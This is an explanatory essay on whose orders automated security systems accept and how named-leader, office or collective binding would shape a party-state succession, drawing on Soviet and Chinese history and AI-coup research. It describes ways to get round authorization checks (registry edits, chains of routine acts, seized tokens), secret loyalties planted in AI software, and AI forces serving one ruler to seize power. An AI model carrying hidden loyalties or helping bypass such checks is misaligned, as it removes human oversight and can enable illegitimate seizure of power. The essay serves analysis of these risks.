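# Whose Orders Automated Security Forces Accept: Leader, Office or Ruling Body, and What Each Means for Succession

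## What does it mean for an automated security system to answer to someone?

An automated security force is a set of machines that do the work of guards, police and soldiers, such as drones that patrol, cameras that recognise faces, robots at gates and weapons that find their own targets. Like any armed body, it needs a rule about whose orders to follow. Human guards rely partly on law and partly on their own judgement, and in a crisis they can hesitate, consult others or change sides. For machines, somebody has to write the rule down beforehand. A system's binding is the rule inside it that fixes whose authorization it accepts.

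Bindings come in three basic forms. Under named-leader binding, the system accepts orders only from one identified person. Under office binding, it accepts them from whoever the records list as holding a given post. Under collective binding, it accepts an order only when a set number of members of a particular body approve it.

Answering to the leader, the office or the ruling body may look the same in ordinary times, because the leader holds the top post and the ruling body agrees with him. The differences appear when he dies or falls from power, especially in a party-state, where a single party's organs stand above those of the government and no election settles who comes next. Very small forces can decide the outcome at such moments. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study of how a few people could use AI to seize power, cites the sixty troops who deposed the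 president of Dahomey in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

### The night the leader dies

No state has publicly explained how it would determine whose orders an automated guard accepts, so the following case and its institutions are hypothetical. In a party-state, a committee of seven sits at the top of the ruling party, like China's Politburo Standing Committee, and a Central Military Commission (CMC) commands the armed forces. One man leads the party and chairs the commission. He and several colleagues live in a walled compound where drones patrol the perimeter, cameras watch the lanes and motorised gates close the roads. He dies at 2:00 a.m. His doctors and secretary know, as does the commission's vice-chairman, who also sits on the committee of seven. At 2:40 a.m. the vice-chairman orders the machines, in his own name, to seal the compound and let nobody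 in or out.

The system refuses the vice-chairman's order under all three bindings. Under a named-leader binding, the vice-chairman is not the leader. Under an office binding that gives the chairman the right to seal, the registry, which records who holds which post, still lists the dead man as chairman. Under a collective binding that requires four approvals out of seven, the vice-chairman has supplied only one.

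When the leader dies, what someone needs to take control of the system depends on whom it answers to. If it answers to a named leader, they need the dead man's phone or token, which the secretary may have in his pocket. If it answers to an office, they need one line changed in the registry, and for a few hours the official who keeps the registry matters more than most ministers. If it answers to a ruling body, they need three colleagues who are awake, reachable and willing, and each of those colleagues then knows that the leader is dead.

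### How a machine checks an order

A sergeant can recognize his commander's face and voice, but a drone needs a check it can compute, and the standard one is the digital signature. It uses two very long numbers: a private key, which stays inside a device the owner controls, and a public key, which anyone can have. Technicians load a copy of the public key into the drone. To sign an order, the owner's device uses the private key and the text of the order to calculate a string of digits, which it sends with the order. The drone then uses the public key to check that the string matches the text. If someone changes "close the north gate" to "open the north gate" on the way, the check fails. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key, or work out the private key from the public one. Each order also has to carry a time and a serial number, because otherwise someone could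 record a signed order during a drill and replay it a month later.

A valid signature proves that a certain key signed a certain text, but not who was holding the device, whether that person was willing, or whether the key's owner was still alive. Under the named-leader binding, a secretary who has the token and knows the passcode can therefore seal the compound in a dead leader's name. A designer can narrow this gap by also requiring a fingerprint or a live face scan, but then nobody can command the system once the leader is in a coma.

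Office binding also needs a certificate, so that nobody has to reload every drone each time the post changes hands. A certificate is a short statement, signed by an issuing authority with its own key, that ties a public key to a post. For example, it might tie a key to the chairman of the commission until 31 December. The drone stores only the authority's public key. When an order arrives, the drone checks the authority's signature on the certificate and then the chairman's signature on the order. Web browsers do much the same to check that a bank's website belongs to the bank. When a chairman leaves, the authority revokes his certificate by adding its number to a list of withdrawn ones, and issues a new certificate to his successor.

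This scheme depends on the list reaching the drone. A drone that lost its network link at midnight has only yesterday's list, so its designer must decide in advance whether it will accept certificates that may be out of date. If it accepts them, a dismissed chairman can keep commanding any drones he manages to cut off from the network, but if it refuses them, anyone who can jam the network can make the drones reject the lawful chairman's orders.

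Collective binding rests on k-of-n approval, where n is the number of members who may approve an order and k, the threshold, is the number of approvals the system requires. In the simplest version, the drone holds all seven members' public keys and accepts an order once it has counted four valid signatures. In another version, a mathematical procedure splits a single private key into seven shares, so that any four holders can jointly produce one signature but three cannot. The first version records which four members ordered the compound sealed, whereas the joint signature usually doesn't identify the signers, which may matter to the three members who took no part. Setting the threshold is a political question because it determines how many members it takes to block an order as well as how many it takes to approve one.

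### The six settings

Binding and proof are two of six things that every design fixes, whether or not anyone sat down to choose them.

| Setting | The designer's question | In the compound |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Whose orders count? | The leader, the chairman, or four of seven |
| Credential | What proves an order? | A key or token, perhaps with a live face scan |
| Acts that need approval | Which orders must pass the full check? | Sealing every exit, or any closing of a gate |
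| Root authority | Who can change whom the system accepts? | The key-issuing office, the technicians, the leader himself |
| Fallback rule | What happens when no valid order can arrive? | Gates lock, open or stay as they are |
| Standing orders | Do earlier instructions outlive their giver? | "Nobody enters my residence at night" |

The third row can undo the first. Sealing a leadership compound consists of closing gates, which the machines do every night. If the design counts gate-closing as routine, a duty officer at a console can order it with an ordinary login. The vice-chairman then doesn't need the dead man's token or three colleagues, because he can telephone the duty officer. A careful designer would define the restricted act by its effect, such as shutting all exits at once while members of the committee are inside. Even then, an officer could shut the gates one at a time over an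 hour, each time with a plausible reason.

Whether a system is bound to a leader, an office or a ruling body, the binding depends on root authority, the power to change whom the system accepts orders from. Whoever loads the public keys, signs the certificates and installs the software updates can make the vice-chairman's order valid in all three cases. That person could also have planted a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in the software to serve someone other than its declared master.

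Fallback rules determine what an automated force does when nobody can give it valid orders, for instance because the only person with a valid key has died. Drones in the air might land, hold the gates in their last position, or hand control to the nearest human, and each of these favours somebody different. War may already have produced an example. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, in Homeland Security News Wire, describes a report that surfaced in June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had used ten attack drones which lost their communications link and then found and struck Russian soldiers with onboard software. The source is a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, so the account needs some caution. If it is accurate, those drones were set to continue their attack after losing contact.

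A standing order stays in force until somebody withdraws it, which creates a problem when the person who gave it dies. Suppose the leader told the system in spring to admit nobody but doctors to his residence between midnight and six, and he later dies during those hours. His signature on the order is still valid. If standing orders survive the person who gave them, the system keeps the vice-chairman out until six. If they lapse at death, someone has to certify the death to the system, and whoever can do that controls when the doors open.

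Designers can also leave it unclear what a system should obey first. Davidson and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which a military hurriedly buys robots during a crisis. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't clearly specify which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations the robots would then follow illegal orders from the head of state, although no one had decided that they should.

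### What states field in late 2026

Public sources don't show any state guarding its rulers with machines that check orders in these ways. States do field automated weapons for war and machines for policing, but a human operator usually takes the authority's orders and controls the machine.

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention, according to Outlook India's survey *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* Most of the systems that armies describe in public are less autonomous than that. Ukraine's defence ministry said in June that the operator of its new interceptor drones picks the target and gives the command to engage, and the drone then does the rest. Israel's army maintains that analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide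 whether to strike. China's defence ministry said in March that weapons of this kind must remain under human control. These are official statements, and units may act differently in combat.

The clearest reported exception is a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. Outlook India, citing an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that human operators directed the drone towards the station and its software chose the exact target there. Homeland Security News Wire adds that the wreckage apparently had no antenna for contacting an operator, and that Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself entirely. Both accounts could be true if the operators set the destination before launch. The findings come from the Ukrainian side, and Russia has not publicly confirmed them.

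The United States has a written policy that requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but written policy is not always followed in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems once deployed, although the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI encourage such monitoring. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines. The director of the review noted that the guidelines are a memo and not a department instruction. The sample is tiny and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, if officials follow guidance on monitoring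 this unevenly, a rule about who may command the machines would need to be more binding than a memo. The department also wants a single Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, which Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) describes as still a concept.

International rules do not address the question either. In November 2026, the states party to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but they did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The dispute in Geneva concerns how much control humans must have over such weapons. Each government would still have to decide for itself which human has that control when two people claim to be in charge of the state.

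Policing comes closer to the compound, and the fullest public descriptions come from China, mostly from state media, city officials and manufacturers who have reasons to make it sound impressive. *How to catch a baddie*, in The Straits Times, reports that Chinese spending on IT for public security rose from 10.8 billion yuan in 2015 to 25.5 billion in 2025. In the Bantian area of Shenzhen, a robotic police station has opened with humanoid robots, robot dogs, drones and self-driving patrol cars, which the authorities say can patrol certain zones entirely on their own. Dnes.bg's *Роботи полицаи патрулират по улици в Китай* reports that live video goes to a control centre where operators watch, give commands and move the machines. In NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force*, the authorities describe the robots as assistants to officers rather than replacements. In Wuxi, a squad of police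 robots reports incidents to a command centre, from which officers can direct them through augmented-reality glasses. The squad's independent patrols of housing estates were still partly a plan when Ji (2026) described them in *AI-empowered safety*. Wuhan has drones at 146 stations. An official quoted in Xinhua's *من أعماق البحيرات إلى شوارع المدن* (2026) said that a drone given a task plans its own route and takes off from the nearest station, usually arriving within five minutes.

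In Wuhan a human supplies the task and the machine works out the rest. The Straits Times describes a police robot dog that acts with less human direction, firing a net at a person who raises a knife. It is trained to respond on its own in more than 200 situations, and its maker, Nexwise, has sold such devices to 30 Chinese cities. Nobody approves each use of the net, but somebody approved the situations the dog responds to, so its behaviour is a standing order that a change of police chief would not by itself alter.

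In late 2026, these machines mostly obey the person at the console, who obeys a human superior. Roff argued on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva that rulers have always had to keep the people who carry out their violence content, and that autonomous weapons could free them from this. A reader replied that even remotely operated riot robots could loosen this constraint. They could need fewer operators than the police they replace, and those operators could sit in a few buildings, where a handful of armed loyalists could manage them and digital records would show what each one did. No actual case supports this argument yet. Applied to the compound, it suggests that the vice-chairman should send someone to the control room before he worries about keys.

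### Why nuclear command is the nearest precedent, and where it stops helping

The longest experience with machinery that must itself tell valid orders from invalid ones comes from nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states have had to decide who can order a launch, how the crew will know that the order is real, and what happens if contact with the capital is lost. In *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, a study of how new technology might change China's nuclear command, Kania (2019) reports that the country's missile force is under the direct command of the Central Military Commission (CMC) and that China prefers high-level, centralised control of strategic weapons. Such control is harder to maintain over submarines, which are difficult to reach under water, and this raises the question of how much authority to delegate to the people on board. Drone designers face the same problem when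 they choose a fallback rule. Kania also reported that no nuclear units were known to have joined the electronic command platform that links the rest of the armed forces. The missile force kept dedicated systems for them, with radio, fibre-optic and satellite links. China was still building up its submarine and bomber forces in 2019, so parts of her account may be out of date.

The comparison with nuclear command weakens because police act far more often. Nuclear command exists to control one act, which no state has performed in war since 1945, while a police force takes orders all day. Xinhua reports that Wuhan's drones have helped handle more than 400 traffic accidents on elevated roads since August 2025, which is about one a day for one use in one city. A committee of seven could reasonably require four signatures before a missile launch, but it cannot meet before every take-off when the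 drone should arrive in five minutes. A security force therefore has to reserve high-level approval for a short list of acts and leave a much longer list to operators. In a nuclear force, delegation is an awkward exception made necessary by submarines, but a police force could not function without it.

Delegation on that scale brings back the problem with the gates. A series of small permitted acts can seal a compound, track a politician's car from camera to camera or keep a minister from reaching a meeting. A nuclear launch can't be assembled this way, so a state can put its strongest lock in one place. Daily use probably also weakens credentials, because people who sign in forty times a shift lend each other tokens and leave consoles open. A missile crew under constant inspection has less occasion to do this. Separate wiring is also harder to copy, because the cameras that would be used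 to track a rival on the night the leader dies are also used for everyday traffic monitoring.

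## How have human guards and soldiers decided successions in party-states?

In the imagined compound, the vice-chairman has to satisfy a machine's rule. Politicians who moved against a rival after a leader's death in Moscow in 1953 and Beijing in 1976 had to deal with bodyguards, the commander of the capital's troops, and generals with tanks. China still depends on such units. *Terminal Authority* (Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Chinese party's succession problem, ranks the Beijing Garrison as the army's most important unit for coup-proofing the capital, next to the Central Guards Bureau, which protects the party's leaders. By late July 2025 the garrison had gone four months without a commander, its longest gap since the early 1960s.

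These units rarely receive orders whose legality is settled. Torigian (2022), in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, a history of the power struggles after Stalin and Mao, argues that party rules were too weak and ambiguous to show which of two competing orders was legitimate. The men who enforced a decision therefore had to judge either the order or the people behind it.

### Beria's arrest, June 1953

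Stalin died on 5 March 1953 without leaving a successor. Georgy Malenkov became premier, and Lavrenty Beria ran the interior ministry, which controlled the political police. Beria courted his colleagues and pushed popular reforms, and Torigian finds little real difference between his policies and theirs. But they feared his ministry because they thought he might be listening to their conversations and knew he had access to old files that could ruin them.

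An ordinary vote to remove Beria looked dangerous because his men guarded the building. Nikita Khrushchev, then one of the less prominent members of the Presidium, the party's top body, explains in Time's *Khrushchev* that the Presidium's bodyguards obeyed Beria and could have arrested everyone else on his order. The plotters turned to the army. General Kirill Moskalenko agreed to make the arrest, and ten other generals and marshals joined him, including Georgy Zhukov. Officers normally had to hand in their weapons when they entered the Kremlin, so Nikolai Bulganin, the defence minister, arranged for these men to keep theirs.

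On 26 June the officers waited in a room next to the Presidium's meeting. It is still unclear who told them to come in, because no official transcript has surfaced and the participants told different stories. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that a rattled Malenkov pressed a secret button and, as premier, proposed that the officers detain Beria, but he told an adviser that he had called the vote and given Moskalenko the order himself. Malenkov's assistant claimed that Malenkov had forced the whole plan on Khrushchev and Bulganin. Several Presidium members jumped from their seats when the officers entered, and Zhukov thought some of the members took him for the leader of a military coup.

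None of the candidates had the authority to give that order. Under the party's constitution, decisions about its leaders belonged to the Central Committee, the larger body for which the Presidium acted between sessions. Removing a Committee member took a two-thirds majority, and the accused had a right to attend. The plotters informed the Committee afterwards and kept Beria away from it. Malenkov's draft speech for the Presidium meeting proposed only that Beria lose the deputy premiership and take over the oil industry.

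The political scientist Brian Taylor thinks the officers who arrested Beria had every reason to see the order as a legitimate one from the party and the government. Torigian doubts it. Another marshal had already turned the job down, and Moskalenko took care in his memoirs to describe the arrest as an assignment from the party, its Central Committee and its Presidium, although most of the Committee knew nothing about it. Moskalenko also refused to interrogate Beria with only two policemen joining him, and demanded that other senior officers take part. Zhukov had a simpler motive. He believed Beria had once tried to have him arrested, and wrote that he took on the task gladly.

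The plotters bypassed Beria's guards rather than winning them over. At Zhukov's suggestion, the army held an exercise in Kalinin that drew the commander of the Moscow military region, a supporter of Beria, out of the capital, and Moskalenko took over his post. While held under guard in a lounge, Beria tried to signal to the Kremlin guards outside. Around midnight, thirty armed officers arrived to replace those guards, and the army then drove him to a garrison. Tank divisions took up positions in Moscow, troops surrounded the ministry's buildings and the other leaders received new bodyguards. The political police did not come to their minister's rescue. Torigian thinks this was probably because they did not want a civil war with an army that already held him.

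The Kremlin guards were in effect bound to an office, since they answered to the interior minister. Machines bound the same way would have obeyed Beria's signal if he had managed to keep his token. Thirty officers could not have relieved them by walking up and taking their places, so somebody would have had to change the registry before midnight.

### The arrest of the Gang of Four, October 1976

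Mao Zedong died on 9 September 1976. He had surprised his colleagues by choosing Hua Guofeng as his successor over his closest radical allies, who were his wife Jiang Qing, Zhang Chunqiao, Wang Hongwen and Yao Wenyuan, soon known in the party as the Gang of Four. All four sat on the Politburo, and Zhang and Wang held two of the four seats on its Standing Committee. Hua and Marshal Ye Jianying held the other two.

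On 6 October the central guard unit arrested all four. Hua had planned the arrests with Ye and with Wang Dongxing, who ran the unit, and only a few others knew the details. In ChinaTalk's *Elite Power Struggles in the CCP*, Torigian says Hua relied very heavily on Wang's bodyguard regiment, and the army was the ultimate guarantor that the arrests would succeed.

Hua could probably have won a vote in the Politburo. Torigian counts at least six votes for him, perhaps nine, against the four's own. But the losers might then have appealed to the Central Committee, as Khrushchev had done to survive a hostile majority in 1957, and the plotters had that precedent in mind. Ye and the party elder Chen Yun went through the Committee's membership several times and concluded that they could not be sure of winning there. Hua also feared that an open split would end in civil war, since the four had allies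 in the provinces and controlled the media.

Ye and Wang Dongxing justified the arrests only after they had taken place. Ye presented them as fulfilling Mao's wishes. Mao had criticised the four, but he had also said that the problem was not a big one and could wait for years. Wang told the Politburo that the four had been preparing a coup, a charge that later historians reject. Ye conceded that the method was exceptional and said that the party would never use it again. The Central Committee had not decided on the arrests. Jiang Qing raised the question at once in a letter to Hua, writing that people claiming to act on his order had put her in isolation and that she did not know whether the Committee had decided this.

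Nobody with troops came to help the four, although Zhang Chunqiao's posts should have let him call on some. He headed the army's General Political Department and was political commissar of both the Nanjing military region and the Shanghai garrison. But senior officers regarded him as a journalist who had never fought a campaign. At one meeting in Shanghai he banged on the table, pointed to the insignia on his uniform and demanded respect for it. Wang Hongwen complained that he and Zhang had no idea who the officers were whose promotions they had to approve. A force with an office binding would have ignored all this, checked that Zhang held his posts and obeyed any order those posts entitled him to give.

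The generals treated Hua's offices much as they had treated Zhang's. Within a day of the arrests the Politburo made Hua chairman of the party and of the Central Military Commission. The following August, at a celebration of the army's founding, the crowd rose to applaud a giant portrait of Deng Xiaoping, a veteran of the revolutionary war who had returned to work less than a month earlier. Staff officers mocked a notice from the party centre that called this a serious political incident. The son of one general recalled that commanders asked who these people were to issue orders, now that Mao and the other great figures were gone. Over the next few years Deng displaced Hua. The generals were following something like an unwritten named-leader binding to Deng.

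### General Xu Qinxian's refusal, May 1989

By 1989 Deng was China's paramount leader, though Zhao Ziyang was the party's general secretary. On 17 May, Deng decided at a meeting in his home to impose martial law on Beijing, where students had occupied Tiananmen Square. Zhao accepted the decision but would not enforce it, and he lost his post. The succession and the soldiers' obedience therefore both came into question in the same week.

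A day later the army's leaders called in Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the elite 38th Group Army in neighbouring Hebei province. He was in a Beijing hospital with kidney stones. For decades outsiders knew only the outline of what he did next. Jacobs and Buckley reported in *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* that he had told a historian he would rather lose his head than be a criminal in the eyes of history. In November 2025, a six-hour video of his court-martial appeared online. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to 17 March 1990. In The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025), the historian Wu Renhua says he checked the details and found the footage authentic, and two other historians of the protests see no reason to doubt it.

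On 18 May, the political commissar of the Beijing Military Region, Liu Zhenhua, and his colleagues gave Xu an order from the Central Military Commission for his army to send 15,000 soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into Beijing by 20 May. According to the indictment, translated in Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), Xu asked for the legislature's standing committee and the full State Council, the cabinet, to discuss so serious a step, and said that the state, not the party, should issue such an order.

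In court, Xu disputed part of this. According to the condensed transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he denied having called it inappropriate to issue the order in the party's name. He said he had suggested that the Politburo, the State Council and the Central Military Commission meet about it. He had added that the National People's Congress, the legislature, could discuss it too, because the military now belonged to the state system.

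In the prosecutors' version, Xu challenges the party's command of the army. In his own, he accepts that command but wants more bodies to confirm a drastic order before he acts on it, which is close to asking for a collective binding. Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, leans towards Xu's account. Few officers of his rank would have denied that the party commanded the army, and the prosecutors had a reason to stress the legislature, because the leadership had feared that spring that the legislature might slip out of party control. But Xu was facing prison and also had reason to play down what he had said.

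Yang Shangkun, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, said on 24 May that some people in the army believed a valid order needed signatures from Deng, Zhao and Yang himself. Under that rule, Zhao could have blocked martial law by refusing to sign. But commanders had passed the order down by word of mouth, so Xu had no signatures to check. At his trial, Xu said that he would have preferred a written order because his memory was poor, but that he had accepted that one could follow later.

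Xu's refusal was also less complete than in the legend. He went to the duty room and relayed the order to his army's political commissar by secure telephone, but said he could not command the operation himself. He told his superiors that they could appoint him and could also dismiss him. On 19 May fellow officers talked him into leading the troops, but Yang had decided the night before to remove him. The court sentenced him to five years in prison.

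The 38th Group Army marched without Xu Qinxian, the commander who had refused to lead it. Residents stopped it from reaching the centre of Beijing on 20 May 1989, but two weeks later, under a new commander, it fought its way in and shot protesters and bystanders. Troops killed hundreds of people that night and the next day, and by some estimates thousands. Xu's refusal somewhat embarrassed the leadership, because the news reached the students immediately, but it did not stop the operation. Yang Shangkun quickly found a replacement, which weakens the case for relying on human refusal as a safeguard.

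### Why units follow the side they expect to win

The political scientist Naunihal Singh offers an explanation of why a lone refusal achieves so little, and why Beria's police stood by. His *Seizing Power* (2014) treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player does best by making the same choice as the others. An officer may prefer one side, but above all he wants to avoid ending up with the losers or firing on fellow soldiers, so he tries to guess what the other units will do while they try to guess what he will do. Plotters succeed when they make it look as if they have already won. They seize radio stations because a broadcast gives every unit the same news, and each unit knows that the others have heard it. On this account, the number of troops on each side and the officers' private sympathies matter less than what everyone expects to happen.

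Singh interviewed participants in coup attempts in Ghana and assembled a data set of more than 400 attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000. Attempts by top commanders succeeded most often and attempts from the lower ranks least often. His theory predicts this, because generals can shape expectations by calling a meeting, while sergeants have to capture a transmitter first. This pattern alone doesn't prove the theory, since generals usually also command more troops.

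The party-state cases fit Singh's account fairly well. By the time the political police learned of Beria's arrest, the army held him and had tanks in the city, so resistance would have meant joining the losing side. When the Gang of Four's allies in Shanghai saw the evidence against the four, one said that the plotters had grabbed them first and would look for material afterwards. The arrests had already been made, and Shanghai gave way. In 1989 the leaders seem to have tried to keep commanders from expecting one another to refuse. Wu Renhua told The New York Times that they may have summoned generals one at a time so that the generals could not share their doubts. Another general at Xu's meeting testified that the room fell silent for about a minute after Xu spoke. At Xu's trial, prosecutors read out foreign news reports and leaflets about him as evidence of the harm he had done. If Singh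 is right, the harm was real, because each report showed other commanders that a refusal was possible.

Torigian's emphasis on prestige helps explain where these expectations come from. In 1989, a majority of the Politburo Standing Committee thought martial law a terrible idea, but the military saw Deng as its natural leader. Each commander could expect the others to obey Deng, which made obeying him the safe choice.

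Most deaths of rulers never put soldiers in this position. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, in *When Dictators Die* (2016), counted 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime outlived the leader in 92 per cent of cases. The people around a dead dictator usually have a strong common interest in keeping the system they benefit from, so they agree on a successor. The night in the compound is therefore not a typical succession, and a state that designs its guards around it may be preparing for the rarer case. But the count measures only whether regimes survived. The Soviet and Chinese regimes also survived the deaths of Stalin in 1953 and Mao in 1976, though one contender was executed after the first and four were imprisoned after the second. Automated guards would probably matter more to who wins power within the party than to whether the party keeps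 ruling.

### What automation removes

Davidson and colleagues note that even dictators rely on other people to fight, administer and work for them. They argue that advanced AI could end that reliance, because a ruler could build a force with singular loyalty, meaning that it openly serves one person or a small group. He would not need to win over supporters, and he could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their effect, since machines could do the strikers' jobs.

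Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how a similar loss could happen without anyone plotting it. They argue that states and economies serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. They add that the importance of this dependence is easy to miss because it has always been there. On their reasoning, a party-state that automated its guards simply to save money or to watch more streets could also lose the check that human guards provide.

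Both arguments are forecasts, but the historical cases show the opportunities for refusal and delay that automation would remove. In 1953 a marshal refused to arrest Beria, so the plotters had to risk asking other people, and the political police could see which side was winning and stay out of the fight. Xu's fellow officers had to press him that evening and again the next day before he agreed. In August 1991 enough units held back for a coup in Moscow to collapse. A drone would carry out a valid order unless its designers had programmed it to refuse, and checking the signature would take a fraction of a second. Machines that only check authorizations would act regardless of which side was winning.

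Automated forces could make a contested succession bloodier as well as faster. In Singh's account, most coups are short because units want to be on the winning side, and those that expect to lose give up. Two groups of drones that accept orders from rival leaders would have no such reason to stop, and might fight until somebody withdrew the orders or the batteries ran out. Automation would also bring some clarity about where orders came from. Jiang Qing could have learned from a signed order which key had authorized her arrest, and historians with a log of such orders might not have had to argue over who summoned the officers in 1953.

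The strongest reply is that people still operate the machines, load the keys and write the supplier's updates, and any of them can refuse. This is a fair description of the present, since police robots in Chinese cities still work mostly under officers in control rooms. Davidson and colleagues say the danger they describe depends on AI far more capable than today's. Until such AI exists, a ruler who wants to seal a compound needs somebody's cooperation.

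Automation changes how many people a leader needs and how much they know. Xu understood what the army wanted from him because his superiors told him about the troops, vehicles and weapons. A technician who renews a certificate may not know what it will later permit. But the technician can resist in a way Xu could not, by reporting a false fault and delaying the system for hours without ever admitting that he did it on purpose. Nobody knows how many technicians would do this, because no succession has yet depended on one.

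Suppliers have influence earlier, when they decide what the software will do. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent providers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. They wrote this advice mainly for democracies. In a party-state, the suppliers all depend on the same leadership for their contracts and licences, and an executive who refused an order would probably be removed about as quickly as Xu was.

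As the machines improve, fewer people may also be in a position to refuse an order or expose a plot. In 1953 the plotters needed eleven senior officers to arrest Beria and thirty more men to replace the guards, and any of them could have warned him. At an automated compound, plotters might need only two or three people in a control room. Davidson and colleagues expect that leaders of AI projects could in time replace their own staff with loyal AI systems. A ruler who did the same to his technicians would no longer need human cooperation to run his guard.

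## What happens at the leader's death if the systems answer to him by name?

A ruler who could run his guard without anyone's cooperation would probably want named-leader binding, which would make the guard answer only to him. No state is known to have built such a force, so the best evidence on how it might behave comes from monarchies, an army that swore obedience to one man by name, and nuclear command.

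### What the ruler gains while he lives

Regime insiders removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and popular uprisings removed only 32, according to Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). To remove a ruler, an insider usually needs some of the ruler's own armed men to change sides or stand aside. In October 1964 Leonid Brezhnev and his allies called the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, back from a holiday on the Black Sea and voted him out. Khrushchev's bodyguards belonged to the KGB, whose chairman, Vladimir Semichastny, had joined the plot. By his own account, Semichastny replaced the guards at Khrushchev's residences while the leaders met.

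The best argument for binding guards to a leader by name is that Khrushchev's would have ignored both the vote and Semichastny. No commander, minister or deputy can turn the force on a living ruler, because it accepts orders from none of them. Nobody can gain that power through a promotion or by altering the record of who holds which post. The binding would also have settled the question General Xu raised in 1989 about which bodies had to authorize an order. A ruler who felt safe from the head of his guard might purge fewer holders of that job, though no case shows this.

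Systems that answer to the leader by name could help him seize power, and they also make him very hard to remove peacefully. Khrushchev's colleagues could safely let him live after they ousted him, and he died on a pension in 1971. Semichastny later claimed that Brezhnev had sounded him out about killing Khrushchev and that he had refused. If votes and arrests both fail, plotters have to separate the leader from his device or kill him, and whether killing him helps them depends on what the machines do after his death.

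### If the machines freeze

An automated force can't detect the leader's death directly, but it can detect that he has stopped sending messages. A designer would probably have him sign a short renewal at fixed intervals and make the machines refuse all orders once a renewal is overdue. The interval is hard to choose. If renewals are daily and the leader dies an hour after signing one, the system treats him as alive for another 23 hours. Hourly renewals would shorten that gap, but his guard would stop accepting orders whenever he slept.

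Once the machines freeze, no contender can use them, and the struggle depends on human units again. In the compound, the vice-chairman would call the capital's garrison commander, much as Beria's enemies turned to the army in 1953. Rivals who expected a freeze would court officers who still command people beforehand, and ministers might resist automating their own troops. Some would also see that killing the leader removes both him and his protection. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (38 North, 2022), a study of how North Korea might command its nuclear weapons, describes the same weakness to outside enemies, who have a powerful reason to target Kim Jong Un if everything depends on his own order.

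A freeze would also make the death public. If every drone over the capital landed in the same minute, each commander would know that something had happened to the leader and that the others knew it too. But commanders could not learn from the landing who was winning, as they could from the radio broadcasts in Singh's account of coups. They might rush to the obvious successor if there is one, but otherwise they would all start guessing at once.

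### If his standing orders go on

On 1 March 1953, Stalin's guards at his country house heard nothing from his rooms all day. According to their later accounts, they were not allowed to enter unless he called, and they were afraid to try. Late in the evening one of them went in, using the day's post as an excuse, and found Stalin on the floor after a stroke. Doctors arrived only the next morning. An automated system with the same instruction would have kept waiting for his call.

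If the leader's standing orders remain in force after he dies, cameras still track the people he distrusted, gates still shut out those he barred, and arrests he approved still go ahead. Anyone he targeted has every reason to disable the system or reach the technicians before an arrest happens. Those whom the orders favour will argue that the leader's last wishes must stand. China had a similar argument after Mao's death. In February 1977 Hua Guofeng's supporters published the formula that the party should uphold whatever decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given. This suited Hua, whom Mao had chosen. Deng and his allies attacked the "two whatevers", and by the end of 1978 the party had dropped them. Deng's side won by persuading people that Mao's instructions needed to suit new conditions, but persuasion would not stop an automated system from carrying out its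 orders.

While the leader is alive, this design gives people a reason to seek his signature. An ailing ruler signs what his staff put in front of him, and a standing order signed in his last month could give its beneficiary more power than a ministry would. He could also protect himself by instructing the machines to detain the whole committee of seven if he dies by violence. That would remove the incentive to kill him that a freeze creates. But the instruction deters nobody unless the committee knows about it, and the machines would depend on somebody's report to tell a murder from a heart attack.

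### If an heir is already enrolled

A third possibility is that the machines store a second public key, belonging to the heir, which stays dormant while the leader lives and becomes valid when his renewals lapse or when named doctors sign a death certificate. The force then passes to the heir within minutes, leaving no leaderless force for the vice-chairman to seize.

Dictators are notoriously slow to name successors. John Herz explained why in *The Problem of Successorship in Dictatorial Regimes* (1952), published a year before Stalin died without naming one. Once officials know who will rule next, they start to serve him. The heir has to encourage them, because without a following he may not survive the first weeks after the ruler's death, but a following strong enough to protect him then may also be strong enough to remove the ruler early. Scholars call this the crown-prince problem. In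 *Autocracy* (1987), the economist Gordon Tullock stressed the heir's motive. The named heir gains more than anyone else from the ruler's death and has reason to hasten it, because he may fall out of favour if he waits.

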